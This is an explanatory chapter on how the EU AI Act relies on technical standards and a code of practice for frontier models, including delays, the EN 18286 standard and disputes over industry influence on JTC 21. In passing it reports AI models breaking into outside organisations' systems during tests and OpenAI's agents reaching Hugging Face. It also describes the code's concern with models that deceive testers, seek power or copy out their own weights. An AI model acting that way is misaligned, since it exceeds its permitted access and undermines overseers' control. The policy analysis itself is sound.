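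A buyer's requirements can also spread a bad standard. Companies that wanted NIST certification for Dual EC had to use the NSA's points, even after Shumow and Ferguson had publicly explained what was wrong with them.

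## Standards for AI: the European Union's AI Act

The European Union can influence AI companies without grants or purchases because it can decide who may sell AI to its 450 million people. Its AI Act, published in July 2024, sets duties for developers in broad terms and leaves most of the technical detail to standards that others write.

### How a standard gains legal force

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that sorts job applications. A company selling a hiring tool would want to know whether wrongly rejecting 5% of good applicants is appropriate and how to measure that rate, but the Act contains no figure.

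Since 1985, the EU has dealt with this problem through harmonised standards. The European Commission, its executive, requests them from organisations such as CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards institutes. In 2021, CEN and CENELEC created a joint committee for AI, JTC 21. Experts appointed by the national institutes draft each standard, the public can comment during an enquiry, and the institutes normally hold a formal vote. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

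A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat it as complying with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough. Most companies therefore have a strong reason to follow the standards, even though they are officially voluntary.

The European Commission has limited control over the content of the standards. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as non-voting observers. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard but can't rewrite its technical content. If a standard is inadequate, the Commission can issue its own "common specifications", though it had no plans to do so.

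Its reviewers use a checklist to assess whether requirements are clear and tests are reproducible. Reproducible tests let outsiders settle arguments about ciphers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

### Late standards and a later law

| | Original date | What happened |
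|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | New deadline of August 2026; first standard cited in October 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, fourteen months before the Act was published, so the committee started work without knowing the final wording. The committee missed the first deadline, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The second deadline was August 2026, according to slides from the Council of the EU, and most of the standards missed it too.

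In October 2025, to save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. The committee would deal with any comments in the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary, but it means that companies may adopt a version with a flaw that someone found during the enquiry, before the committee fixes it.

The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties that November. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted "standards, specifications and guidelines" to be ready before the duties applied. It also reports that large technology companies had lobbied for easier rules and the US government had raised concerns.

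The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. Late standards were a main reason stated in its preamble for the postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities and procedures for assessing compliance (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The preamble isn't enough evidence to judge how much the lobbying mattered.

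The Commission had wanted to tie the new dates to the standards being ready, with a final cut-off. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension. Fixed dates were the better choice because the people drafting the standards, some of whom work for companies that the law will bind, could otherwise have postponed the law by working slowly. But legislators have already moved fixed dates once and could do so again.

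By late 2026 the Commission had cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect on 14 October 2026, more than three years after the original request. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 documents that JTC 21 has published and 35 under development. The published ones include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard for the skills of professional AI ethicists. Companies are still waiting for harmonised standards on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity.

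### What a management standard checks

CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the new standard "changes everything". The standard gives companies a framework for governing, documenting and controlling a system from design to use. Under the Commission's checklist, standards should preferably set requirements for products rather than for the companies that make them, but Article 17 of the Act specifically requires a management system, so this standard had to set requirements for companies.

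ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023, also concerns an organisation's procedures. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and audit itself. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does so. For example, the auditor could confirm that a company tests every model for deception, keeps the results and has a manager who must read them. The auditor would not learn from this whether the test can catch a deceptive model.

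Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and in 2026 its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. The certificate did not guarantee how a model would behave, so the break-ins don't show that the auditor made a mistake.

The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy Article 17, partly because the standard and the Act define risk differently. ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects disabled applicants and nobody sues, the applicants are harmed but the vendor's objectives may be unaffected.

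The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is looser still. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation assigns responsibilities, works out where a system could cause harm, measures the risks, and decides what to do about them. NIST offers no certificate and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so two companies could both follow the framework and one could release a model that the other would hold back.

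Even a document about procedures involves some choice of values. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. An organisation that relied on the revised list of harms might never look for those removed.

Good procedures can still prevent accidents. A careful check of the test environment might have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face, whatever their aims. But a company can't find a model's hidden aims by following a procedure unless the procedure includes a test that can detect them.

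### A faster route for frontier models

None of the harmonised standards in preparation is specifically for frontier models. The Act treats these as general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for that category. It points developers to a code of practice instead.

Work on the code began in September 2024, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about two months late. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, chaired the group on technical measures against the most serious risks. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained that model developers also got separate workshops with the experts.

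OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

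The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers must always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible causes includes deception, power-seeking and misalignment with human intent or values, so developers have to assess alignment.

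A developer that signs must decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, test the model, and hold it back if the risk is too high. The developer sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The tests must be state of the art and designed to reduce the chance that the model deceives the testers. Independent evaluators must usually take part. If a model copies its own weights out of the company, the developer has five days to report it.

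The code is much more relevant to alignment than EN 18286, but developers still set their own limits, subject to the AI Office's judgement. The code also can't make up for the lack of a reliable test for hidden aims. But it requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods, so if researchers invent a better test, developers should have to adopt it without waiting for a committee to redraft the rules. Few other institutions offer alignment researchers such a direct way to get their work used.

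The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code also requires a developer to assign four jobs within the company: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance that the system works. The developer must give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. The AI Office could now ask about a shortage of computing power like the one reported at OpenAI's Superalignment team, at least where the researchers were also responsible for managing risk.

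Following the code doesn't give a developer a presumption of conformity, so signing it provides less legal certainty than following a cited standard would.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, whereas UK AISI has no such powers.

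These powers are too new to judge by their results. They also give the Commission less control over a company that chooses not to sell its newest model in Europe, or that the White House asks to keep that model in the United States.

### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory also accuses large technology companies of dominating JTC 21. Of the 143 committee members it counted, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% came from civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*.

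The Commission replied with a different figure, taken from a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. The results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

Both counts could be right. Suppose a hypothetical committee of 100 has 40 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants, and 45 academics, officials and campaigners. Business has 55% of the seats if the consultants count as business, but 60% of the members come from outside industry if they count as independent. Whether a consultant is independent depends on who their clients are, which the public can't find out.

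The Commission holds no official statistics on this. The committee's membership list shows which national institute appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called the lack of access to such information a significant issue, because harmonised standards become part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. In November she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

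The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning law into technical requirements takes people who know how the systems work. Companies will also be the main users of the standards. If the committee adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, it would have to exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and lose much of its expertise.

That is a good argument against excluding companies, but it doesn't justify hiding who they are. An engineer from Google could contribute just as much with "Google" next to her name. The Commission also objects that disclosing draft material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards, and that any disclosure rules would have to take account of their business model. But they don't sell lists of employers, and such a list would let readers judge whether a weak requirement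 suited the people who wrote it.

The number of seats is only a rough guide to influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group and says they contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

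But ANEC and the trade unions have little money for standards work. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, and those sums have to cover standards of every kind. A large company can pay several engineers to attend AI meetings for years, while a campaigner may have to miss some of them.

Neither count proves that industry has captured the committee. A requirement that companies weakened over the objections of other experts would be better evidence, but the public can't look for one while the minutes are confidential. The same secrecy prevents the Commission from showing its critics that they are wrong.

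The expertise argument would be stronger if the Commission asked for standards on frontier models, because the companies know those models best. But the EU would run the same risk that NIST ran with the NSA, since the same few companies would write the tests for their own products. The code of practice is a better way to use their knowledge, because independent experts led the drafting and the companies commented on it.
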